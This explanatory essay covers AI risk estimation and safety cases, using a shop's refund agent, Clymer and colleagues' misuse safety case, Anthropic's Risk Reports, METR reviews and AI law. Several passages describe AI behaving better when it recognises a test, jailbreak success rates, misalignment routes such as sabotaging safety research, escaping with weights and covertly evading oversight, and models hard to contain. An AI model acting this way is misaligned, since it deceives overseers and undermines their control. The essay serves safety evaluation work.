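If the agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured miss rate will be too low. Suppose the shop's safeguards miss 4% of false claims when the agent thinks it is being tested and 15% when it doesn't. If the agent recognises 90% of the test claims as tests, the shop will measure a miss rate of about 5% and release the agent. In real use, where the agent mistakes only 5% of claims for tests, the miss rate will be over 14%. The shop should make its test claims look real, with ordinary spelling mistakes, plausible order histories and realistic customer names.

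### The wrong cases and the wrong testers

A test can also miss a weakness because none of the test cases target it. In the shop's case, convincing fake photos get past both the agent and the checker. If the staff type 30 false claims and attach no photos, the safeguards have about a 78% chance of catching them all. If that happened, the shop would conclude that its miss rate was below 10%, which would be badly wrong once many fraudsters used fake photos.

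The remedy is to test each route in the threat model separately. The first of thirty claims with fake photos would expose the weakness. Testing ten routes this way would take 300 attempts, which is still manageable for a shop. Test cases can also become unreliable if they leak into a model's training data, so Gray Swan keeps its own private.

Finally, the testers may be less capable than the people they stand in for. In FAR.AI's results, 6.3% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points that the random search had found, so the random search ranked the models correctly but greatly understated how vulnerable the weaker two were.

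The shop's clerks know its rules but lack a professional fraudster's experience. The shop could hire a few refund-fraud investigators, give them real accounts and let them keep any refunds they trick the agent into giving. At $50 a refund, this costs little and gives them the same incentive as a fraudster to keep trying.

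## Turning failure rates into an estimate of harm

With a 5.8% miss rate and the $50 cap, the expected 2,000 attempts a year would cost the shop at most $5,800 (2,000 × 0.058 × $50), plus any larger claims that the clerk wrongly approves.

That figure holds only if there are about 2,000 attempts, the test claims resembled real ones, the hired investigators are at least as good as the usual fraudster, and every refund goes through the checker. If the shop writes down these conditions and its evidence for each, it has the start of a safety case.

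### What goes into a safety case

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the British Ministry of Defence's standard definition of a safety case, which ties the case to a particular use and setting. The shop's safety case for an agent with a $50 cap would therefore not cover the same agent with a $500 cap.

To build one, a developer breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until a test can check each of them or an expert can judge it. The shop's broad claim is that it will lose no more than $10,000 a year to wrongful refunds. The smaller claims might be that fraudsters will make no more than 2,000 attempts a year, that no more than one in ten will succeed, and that the agent can't pay more than $50 without a clerk. If fraudsters turn out to make 4,000 attempts, anyone reading the case can see that it no longer supports the $10,000 limit.

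*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* points out that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. They are much newer for advanced AI, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still call the debate about them nascent in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

The easiest argument for a model's safety is that it can't cause the harm at all. Once tests show that it can, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are sufficient, which takes more evidence.

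### Measuring delay

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out such an argument for an imaginary developer whose model could help someone cause large-scale harm. It treats safeguards as a way to slow attackers down. A jailbreak doesn't ruin the developer's case if finding it takes longer than almost anyone would spend.

Their case concerns novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts something as an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The developer measures the delay as follows:

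1. Experts write a set of requests covering the help that a novice would need.
2. Red teamers try to get answers to these requests past the safeguards. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the same model without safeguards.
3. For each red teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent.
4. The developer adds time for any safeguards it tested separately, combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

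The developer might test some safeguards, such as account bans, separately. If it really banned its red teamers, they would spend much of the test locked out. Instead, it tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. It bases the penalty on a separate test of how long people need to get past the identity checks.

Clymer and colleagues want any error in the test to make the safeguards look weaker than they are. The red teamers can pick the easiest requests first, whereas a real novice needs particular answers in a particular order. The red teamers also earn bonuses for getting past the safeguards, and they own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

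### Counting the people who give up

The developer next needs to know how many people the delay would stop. Suppose a novice's project needs 100 answers from the model, and the novice can make use of two a day. With an unprotected model, that takes 50 days. Suppose the red team's results suggest that getting the same 100 answers past the safeguards takes another 150 days. Then:

chance of success after 200 days with safeguards = chance of success after 50 days without them

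If only one in ten of the people willing to spend 50 days would also spend 200, the safeguards have kept the other 90% from getting the model's help.

Clymer and colleagues do this for every length of attempt, and then average:

risk per year = attempts per year × harm per success × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how many people are willing to spend that long. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer subtracts the risk with no model from the risk with the protected model to get the marginal risk.

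The formula assumes that the time people spend fighting the safeguards is wasted. Taken literally, this means strong safeguards could make the world safer than if the model didn't exist, because they would keep determined people busy. A more cautious assumption is that anyone who gives up on the model carries on without it.

Delay matters less when causing the harm takes only a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues say their kind of case is then hard to justify. A customer can make a false claim to the shop's agent in a minute, so the shop is better off with its simple multiplication.

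### A worked estimate

Suppose 100 people a year attempt a severe misuse. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding unaided and a 1 in 1,000 chance with an unprotected model. The safeguards deny help to 90 of them, and those 90 carry on unaided.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 × 1/10,000 | 0.01 |
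| Unprotected model | 100 × 1/1,000 | 0.1 |
| Protected model | 10 × 1/1,000 + 90 × 1/10,000 | 0.019 |

The protected model adds 0.019 − 0.01 = 0.009 events a year. If each event does $1 billion of harm, the added risk is $9 million a year, compared with $90 million without safeguards.

The safeguards remove 90% of what the model adds, but they reduce the total by only 81%, from 0.1 to 0.019. Nothing the developer does to its own model can bring the total below 0.01, since these people can succeed without it.

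The $9 million a year is an average. In most years nothing would happen, but about once in 53 years somebody would cause a billion-dollar disaster, compared with once in 100 years if the model didn't exist.

### When one input is wrong by a factor of ten

The added risk comes down to one product:

added risk = attempts × share who still get help × (chance with the model − chance unaided) × harm per event

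With the original figures, that is 100 × 0.1 × 0.0009 × $1 billion = $9 million. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value used | True value | Added risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 1,000 | $90 million |
| Harm per event | $1 billion | $10 billion | $90 million |
| Share who still get help | 10% | 100% | $90 million |
| Chance with the model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $99 million |
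| Chance unaided | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $9.9 million |

Most errors in the inputs change the estimate by about the same proportion. A lower unaided chance would barely change the estimate, because the unaided chance is already small compared with the chance with the model. But if the unaided chance were ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000, the model would add nothing to the risk.

A developer can roughly test how many people its safeguards stop, but not how many people want to cause a disaster, and the historical record is very little help in estimating that number. With 100 unaided attempts a year, there is an 82% chance of seeing no successful attack in 20 years. With 1,000 attempts a year, the chance is still 14%. Twenty years without a successful attack would therefore make the higher number less plausible without ruling it out.

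The model might also affect the number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number per year, one of six simplifying assumptions in their calculation. They admit that some of the six are false, but think a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. The assumption of a fixed number needs particular care. If news of a helpful model drew in 50 more people, and the safeguards still stopped 90% of everyone who tried, the total with safeguards would be 0.0285 events a year. The added risk would more than double, to $18.5 million, because the newcomers could also succeed without the model's help.

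### The claims underneath the number

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, this calculation supports only part of the argument. Their broad claim is that the model doesn't raise a class of risks above a set threshold. It depends on three others:

- The model can raise those risks above the threshold only by helping novices along the route that the developer studied.
- On that route, the risk stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures.
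- The safeguards will stay in place.

The calculation supports the middle claim, as do several statements about the tests. For example, the developer has to show that the red teamers were more competent than novices, that the safeguards in the test were no stronger than those in real use, and that the model didn't behave differently because it was being tested.

The developer also has to show that it could react in time if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Clymer and colleagues simulated this, with new attempts starting throughout the year and a universal jailbreak appearing partway through. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices need time to complete an attempt. A developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within a month would be quick enough, but not if a novice could do the damage in a few days.

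Clymer and colleagues list only an expert's assessment as evidence for several of these claims, including the one about the route. That is acceptable in an example meant to show the form of an argument, but it means that a case that concludes with a precise figure can rest on much the same kind of judgement as one written entirely in words.

The claim that the safeguards will stay in place may be the weakest of the three. The evidence for it is that the developer has promised to keep them and that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them. Neither point rules out the safeguards being turned off by accident. For example, a software flag left Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers off on its contractor platforms for months.

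### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic also built the misalignment section of its August 2026 Risk Report from claims, but combined them in words. In it, Anthropic assesses whether a model might use its access inside an organisation to cause catastrophic harm, and lists eight ways this could happen, including sabotaging safety research, corrupting a later model's training data and escaping with its own weights.

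The argument starts from three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think its models have. The other two are unknown, and severe enough to contribute to one of the eight routes. Pervasive misalignment would appear in a broad range of situations, so training and testing ought to reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only under narrow conditions, which tests could miss. For each kind:

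risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that nothing prevents

Five of the eight claims supply the factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance and harm | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

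The argument also depends on the other three claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade Anthropic's oversight without being noticed. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is thorough enough that harm by an unlisted route is not a serious worry. Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

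Anyone using this argument has to decide what probabilities its words stand for. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" in Claim 3 to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" in Claim 6 to mean 60%. The chance that pervasive misalignment exists and nothing prevents the harm is then 1% × 40% = 0.4%. Another reader, who takes the same words to mean 5% and 55%, gets 5% × 45% = 2.25%. Both readers could agree with every claim, yet their estimates differ by a factor of more than five.

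The multiplication has the same weakness as multiplying the miss rates of several layers. thezvi notes that, by Anthropic's own account, many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. A model that could hide its intentions would be more likely to have unknown misalignment, and Anthropic would also be less likely to stop the harm. Continuing the invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false. In that case, pervasive misalignment has a 10% chance of existing and nothing prevents the harm 90% of the time. The total becomes:

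90% × 1% × 40% + 10% × 10% × 90% = 0.36% + 0.9% = 1.26%

That is three times the first reader's figure, and most of it comes from the case where Claim 1 fails. thezvi makes a similar objection to Claim 6, arguing that any pervasive misalignment would have gone undetected, and that Anthropic is unlikely to have guarded against something it hadn't detected.

A different objection to Claim 7 is that Anthropic chose its eight routes and then worked on closing them, so its success with those eight is weak evidence about any other route. thezvi compares this with testing a model on questions its developer had already prepared for. The section also leaves out harm from carelessness, because it covers only what a model does on purpose.

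Verbal risk ratings are also hard to add up. Known misalignment, context-dependent misalignment and deliberate engineering are all rated "low", but there is no rule for how many low risks make a medium one. thezvi points out that the total can't be lower than its largest part, so Claim 8 alone rules out an overall rating of "very low". Anthropic instead reached "low" because it thought its claims implied a very low risk from the listed routes, then moved up one level to allow for uncertainty.

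Setting the argument out in numbered claims still has advantages over stating only a conclusion. It let thezvi accept the first four claims with reservations, doubt much of the fifth, and reject the sixth and seventh. It also gives reviewers with little access something to examine. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

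### Asking experts

Experts usually have to estimate the inputs that no test can measure, and their answers can differ enormously. Suppose three specialists put a novice's chance of success with a model at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 270, nearly all of which comes from the most pessimistic answer. The median is 1 in 1,000, and the geometric mean, which averages the number of zeros, is about 1 in 2,150. The choice of average alone can change the estimated harm by a factor of eight, so the developer should decide which one to use before seeing the answers.

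A Delphi study can improve expert estimates. Experts give their estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons without names attached, and then revise their own. This limits the influence of whoever is most senior or talks the most. Asking about small steps also helps. A network specialist may have a good idea of how often an intruder who has stolen one password gets any further, even if they have no useful opinion on the yearly cost of AI-assisted crime.

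SaferAI, a French nonprofit, takes this approach to cyberattacks. Its risk models divide an attack into steps, and experts estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The experts tie these estimates to an AI model's scores on standard tests of hacking skill. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a range of outcomes.

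This makes the reasoning much easier to inspect and lets a developer update the estimate when a new model scores higher, but going from a test score to a real attack still takes judgement. Repeated draws can show how uncertain the experts were, but not which attack methods they left out. If the experts all read the same papers and overlooked the same things, their agreement narrows the range without making it more accurate.

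### False precision

Critics say numerical estimates give false precision, because a figure such as 0.019 events a year looks like a measurement. This criticism is fair if the developer publishes only that figure. Suppose three of the inputs (the number of attempts, the harm, and the extra chance of success that the model gives) are each 90% likely to be within a factor of ten of the truth. If the errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel, but the 90% range for the product still extends to a factor of about 54 in either direction. The $9 million estimate then becomes a range from roughly $170,000 to $490 million.

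A developer could respond by choosing pessimistic inputs, but the effects of those choices also multiply. Doubling each of the four inputs in the formula for added risk makes the estimate 16 times as large, or $144 million. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly cautious evaluations would be "crying wolf" and burden companies for no good reason. It is better to keep the best estimate and the pessimistic one separate, so that decision-makers can see how much of the figure comes from caution.

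Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but still think it is generally more helpful than having no model. They seem right, mainly because a rating such as "low" also has an error range, but an unstated one, so it looks more precise than it is. With numbers, two people who disagree can at least find out whether they disagree about the attackers or about the safeguards.

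The estimate is also more reliable for comparing options than for giving a total. In the worked example, safeguards that denied help to 99% of people instead of 90% would reduce the added risk to a tenth, whether there were 10 attempts a year or 10,000. The developer could be fairly confident that this improvement was worth more than a minor filter without knowing whether the total was nearer $1 million or $100 million. That uncertainty does matter when the developer has to judge whether the total is below an absolute limit on risk.

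The shop can estimate its losses within a much narrower range because it has years of refund records and knows the price of everything it sells. After a month with the agent, it can also compare its forecast with its actual losses.

### Safety cases for training

So far the argument has been about a finished model that a developer wants to release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also applies the term to arguments that a system is safe while its developer is still training it. A model in training may already be able to take actions on the developer's computers, and its abilities can change from week to week.

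In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can easily be made as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. For now it offers initial guidelines on technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation, and is still writing the framework that would turn them into rules.

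## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The shop expects to lose about $5,800 a year to wrongful refunds, which is below its limit of $10,000. Before it releases the agent, someone still has to check that the forecast is believable, take responsibility for the release and write down what would reverse the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic both have procedures for this, and the differences matter even to a small shop.

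### Who recommends and who approves

OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for one model at a time, under its Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic judges the risk from all its models together at regular intervals, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | An internal Safety Advisory Group | In-house experts, who draft a Risk Report |
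| Who approves | The chief executive or a delegate, under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy |
| What they write down | Why the risk is acceptable, and when that reasoning would stop holding | The risk from each threat, the overall risk, and why the benefits justify it |
| What reopens the question | Evidence that undermines the reasoning, such as a serious incident | The next report, or a model that is much more capable or dangerous than earlier ones |

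OpenAI starts with automated tests that serve as proxies for dangerous abilities, and sets in advance the scores that would cause concern. Some of these tests can show that a model hasn't reached a new tier of capability, but not that it has. OpenAI therefore adds evidence that takes longer to gather, such as red teaming by experts, and then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment" with a safety margin. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't release the model until further safeguards have reduced that risk to an acceptable level.

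The most useful part of OpenAI's record is the list of foreseeable conditions under which the justification might fail, because without it nobody would have a reason to revisit the approval. For example, if an approval assumes that no universal jailbreak is in circulation, people know to reopen it when someone publishes one. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models, but it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That exemption is hard to defend, because people may keep using the old model long after the new one arrives.

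Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. After the two executives approve the report, it normally goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission. Both can object, but Anthropic doesn't ordinarily wait for their agreement.

A developer also has to decide whether its own staff may use a model. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers Model 2, an internal model the company doesn't plan to release. According to thezvi, the review before staff could use it was much shorter than a release review and consisted mostly of discussions among key people. The evidence came largely from earlier versions of the model, though Anthropic began with limited use in better-controlled settings. thezvi was glad the review existed, but suggested the main review should perhaps come before wide internal use, which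 may be the most dangerous stage.

### Anthropic's ratings in February and August

Anthropic rated four threats in its February 2026 Risk Report, the first under the new policy, and had revised several of its judgements by August.

| Threat | February rating | Change by August |
|---|---|---|
| AI sabotaging a powerful organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible | Raised to low |
| AI automating research, including AI research | Very low | Raised to low, with less confidence |
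| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | February's rating corrected to low |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Threshold redefined more narrowly |

The reasons for the changes differ. The correction on known weapons followed the discovery that classifiers had been missing from the contractor platforms. thezvi reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the change on sabotage. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products, and that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

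In February, Anthropic concluded that continuing to develop and release models passed "a societal cost-benefit test". On the cost side were the four ratings. The benefits were mostly things that Anthropic thinks it can do only as a leading AI company:

- It can put extra effort into especially useful applications, such as medicine and education.
- It can develop safety practices cheap enough for other companies to copy.
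- It can tell governments and the public what AI is able to do, with the credibility of a company that builds it.

Its examples included discounts of 70 to 75% for nonprofits and the publication of its methods for blocking jailbreaks.

Anthropic did not quantify the risks or the benefits. That is tolerable when the risk is clearly tiny, because almost any real benefit would outweigh it. Anthropic expected the discussion of benefits to matter more if risks rose, and two of the risk ratings have since risen.

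Anthropic also left a potentially large risk out of the ratings. Even if its own models do little direct harm, they may help other developers build similar ones with weaker safeguards. Competitors can train on a model's outputs or work out how it was made, and its commercial success attracts investment to the whole field. Anthropic couldn't say whether faster progress makes the world safer or more dangerous overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic calls this a meaningful caveat to its conclusions about low risk. If the net effect were harmful, it could easily exceed all the direct risks in the table.

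### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, reviewed the section on automated research, which addresses the concern that AI could take over so much AI research that progress would become too fast for anyone to manage. Anthropic argued that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Models had become too good at most of Anthropic's automated tests for the results to rule out that ability, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

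METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, found that the evidence didn't adequately support the section's conclusion. The most important question in the employee survey was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 45%. If the shop had asked its clerks whether the agent would exceed the loss limit, with the same lowest answer, even a unanimous "unlikely" would have been almost no use, because every clerk might have thought the chance was close to 50%.

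Five of the 16 didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. Because Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers, it could move the result in only one direction, although METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

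METR also thought that full automation was the wrong thing to rule out. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of the research, progress could still speed up enormously.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any important field during months of public use. Anthropic was expected to correct its account of the missing answer, so METR prepared an updated review that dropped its objection to that account and a minor one about the same passage, but kept its objections to the survey's design.

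A correct conclusion based on a weak argument is little help in judging the next model, and the next models were considerably more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that METR's wider assessment found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

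On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Its policy therefore requires outside review of any Risk Report that covers such models and has significant redactions.

### What the law requires

Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty to judge residual risk. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as is technically feasible, and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand. The provider must then judge that the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The article sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, and for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk,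 the provider assesses its own compliance.

The Act, as passed in 2024, applied this duty to most such systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers should therefore check the current timetable. A refund agent isn't among the listed uses.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission's power to fine them began a year later. A developer can show that it complies by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. The code has an explicit acceptance step, in which the developer compares each serious risk with criteria it has already written down, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it has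 to restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards, and then reassess the risks. Under the code, as in OpenAI's framework, the developer must also write down its justification and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, mainly requires transparency. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk and how the results affect whether it releases a model. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines which catastrophes count but sets no maximum probability for them. A developer with a lax framework could therefore comply by describing it accurately and following it.

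The US federal government has exercised more control over model releases in practice than its written rules suggest. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as de facto licensing. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The government's power to hold back a model is a real check on its developer, but if its criteria are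 secret, neither developers nor the public can tell whether it applies them consistently.

### Benefits and rivals

Nearly every useful technology harms someone, so a rule that accepted no risk would forbid cars and vaccines. A developer can reasonably consider benefits when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Whether it should also consider competitors' conduct is more disputed, and Anthropic has changed its position on this.

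In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic later said that this promise applied whatever other developers did. In Version 3.4, it separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

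Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 2% while the most careful of three developers leads, and 4% if it pauses and a rival takes over. Pausing would double the risk, which is a reason to continue. But the developer would still be contributing to a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe, which no regulator would accept from a power station. All three developers may also believe that they are the most careful, in which case at least two of them are wrong.

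Anthropic limits its own use of the argument. When it relies on comparisons with other developers because the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, and report what it has done to press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. The company also promises to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk rivals already impose.

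These conditions are sensible, but someone must decide whether the comparison played a major role, and the policy leaves judgement calls about how to interpret it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose approval would otherwise be enough. Anthropic has also promised to delay development if it clearly leads and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Both promises depend on strong evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. It says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

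Britain's safety regulator also weighs benefits against risk, but above an upper limit it normally treats a risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Anthropic's current policy has no comparable limit that applies regardless of what its competitors do. The risk Anthropic accepts could therefore rise over time, as can happen whenever risk is judged against a moving baseline.

### People who never agreed to the risk

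A cost-benefit test adds up gains and losses across everyone, so it can approve a project that benefits one group and harms another. In the earlier example of severe misuse, the protected model added $9 million a year in expected harm. If its users gained $50 million a year, the model would easily pass the test. But the victims of an attack might never have used the model, and nobody would have asked them whether they accepted the risk.

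Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, since a single objector could stop any road or power station. In practice, people consent to such risks indirectly, through governments they can vote out and laws that make companies pay for the harm they cause. The objection therefore makes most sense as an argument about who should set the limit. British regulators already set a limit ten times stricter for the public than for workers, who have some choice about their jobs and are paid for them. No comparable public limit exists for advanced AI, and California's law and the EU code leave the developer to choose how much risk other people should bear.

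A developer might reply that governments know too little to choose well and that waiting for them would also lead to deaths, for example by slowing medical research. That is a good reason to let developers propose a limit and supply the evidence for it, but a weaker reason to let them make the final decision, especially when their investors share in the gains and the public bears most of the harm.

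### Judging one's own product

The people who built a system know it best, and outsiders depend on what the company shows them. Self-assessment can also be candid. thezvi, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, credited Anthropic with disclosing a good deal of alarming information in the August report that it could have kept to itself. Anthropic even included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, although the assessment was of Claude models. In that review, Claude raised a worry that thezvi shared, that a company that knows what it will measure may end up training its models to do well on the measurement.

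But a company has many small opportunities to resolve doubts in its own favour, as the August report's treatment of research speed shows. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Neither version was false, but the public wording was more reassuring because it left out the possibility that the factor might already be above two.

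The company can also change the threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research on July 8, a week before the cutoff for the August report's assessment of its models. Under the new wording, AI can greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold, provided other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define, and that steady progress might well stay steady. The argument is reasonable, but less persuasive because Anthropic has models to release. thezvi expects leading companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and would prefer them to honour it even then, because a commitment is worth little if it lapses whenever it becomes inconvenient. thezvi also expects them to hold back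 a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below a threshold.

Outside review reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's policy bars reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in the company, and the Trust has to approve the reviewer. The Trust can also request a review, though thezvi noted that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic could veto publication of both METR's review of the February report and the October misalignment review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it let the reviewers publish both without redactions.

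For the November assessment, METR had much better access, and it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, given how much of the danger comes from a race. But it leaves readers unable to check the reasoning, so they have to take METR's word for its conclusions. This is still better than taking Anthropic's word, because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer.

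Doubts also come from employees who have seen the evidence. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of its staff and lets them report breaches of the policy anonymously. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

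OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. "Many" could mean a few dozen people or a large share of the staff, and those who worry may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. The report is still strong evidence that people well placed to judge dispute both companies' most important decisions, and a published rating of "low" doesn't show that disagreement.

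### The shop decides

The manager chose the agent and would be embarrassed to drop it, so the manager shouldn't approve it. The clerk who ran the tests writes the recommendation, one of the hired fraud investigators reads it and adds any objections, and the shop's owner decides.

The investigator first objects that the $5,800 leaves out large claims that the clerk wrongly approves. Suppose that 500 of the 2,000 expected attempts are for more than $50, with an average of $280. At a joint miss rate of 5.8%, 29 of them get past the agent and the checker. If the clerk wrongly approves one in ten of those, about three are paid, at a cost of $840. The clerk also keeps the full $5,800 in case fraudsters learn to stay under the cap, which brings the estimate to $6,640.

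The test could also have understated the miss rate by chance. With 29 misses in 500 attempts, the shop can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 8%. At 8%, the same calculation gives $9,120, which is still within the limit. The shop's clerks paid out $7,000 a year on false claims before it started using the agent, so the agent probably adds little or nothing to the risk.

The other limit is $500 on any single loss, and the clerk could still approve a refund above that. The owner therefore has the refund tool reject any larger refund, and the manager handles those few orders without the agent.

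The owner bears most of the financial risk, but honest customers bear some too. If the safeguards turn away 1,000 of them a year, they lose refunds they are owed, and they never agreed to that. The owner requires that anyone the agent refuses can have a clerk review the claim from scratch. This adds about four cases, or half an hour's work, a day to a job that already takes the clerk more than five hours.

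Adding the program that looks for links between accounts and past frauds should cut the 116 wrongful refunds to about 46, saving up to $3,500 a year. If the program costs $1,000 a year to run, the shop should add it even though the agent already meets the limit. The owner doesn't count the saving until a test confirms it.

The owner approves the agent on these terms and records what would end the approval:

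- Fraudsters make more than 3,000 attempts a year, which would bring the expected loss to about $9,900.
- Convincing fake photos appear in more than 7% of attempts. At about 8%, the loss would reach the limit.
- The shop changes the model, the refund tool or the agent's permissions.
- Any refund goes out without passing the checker.

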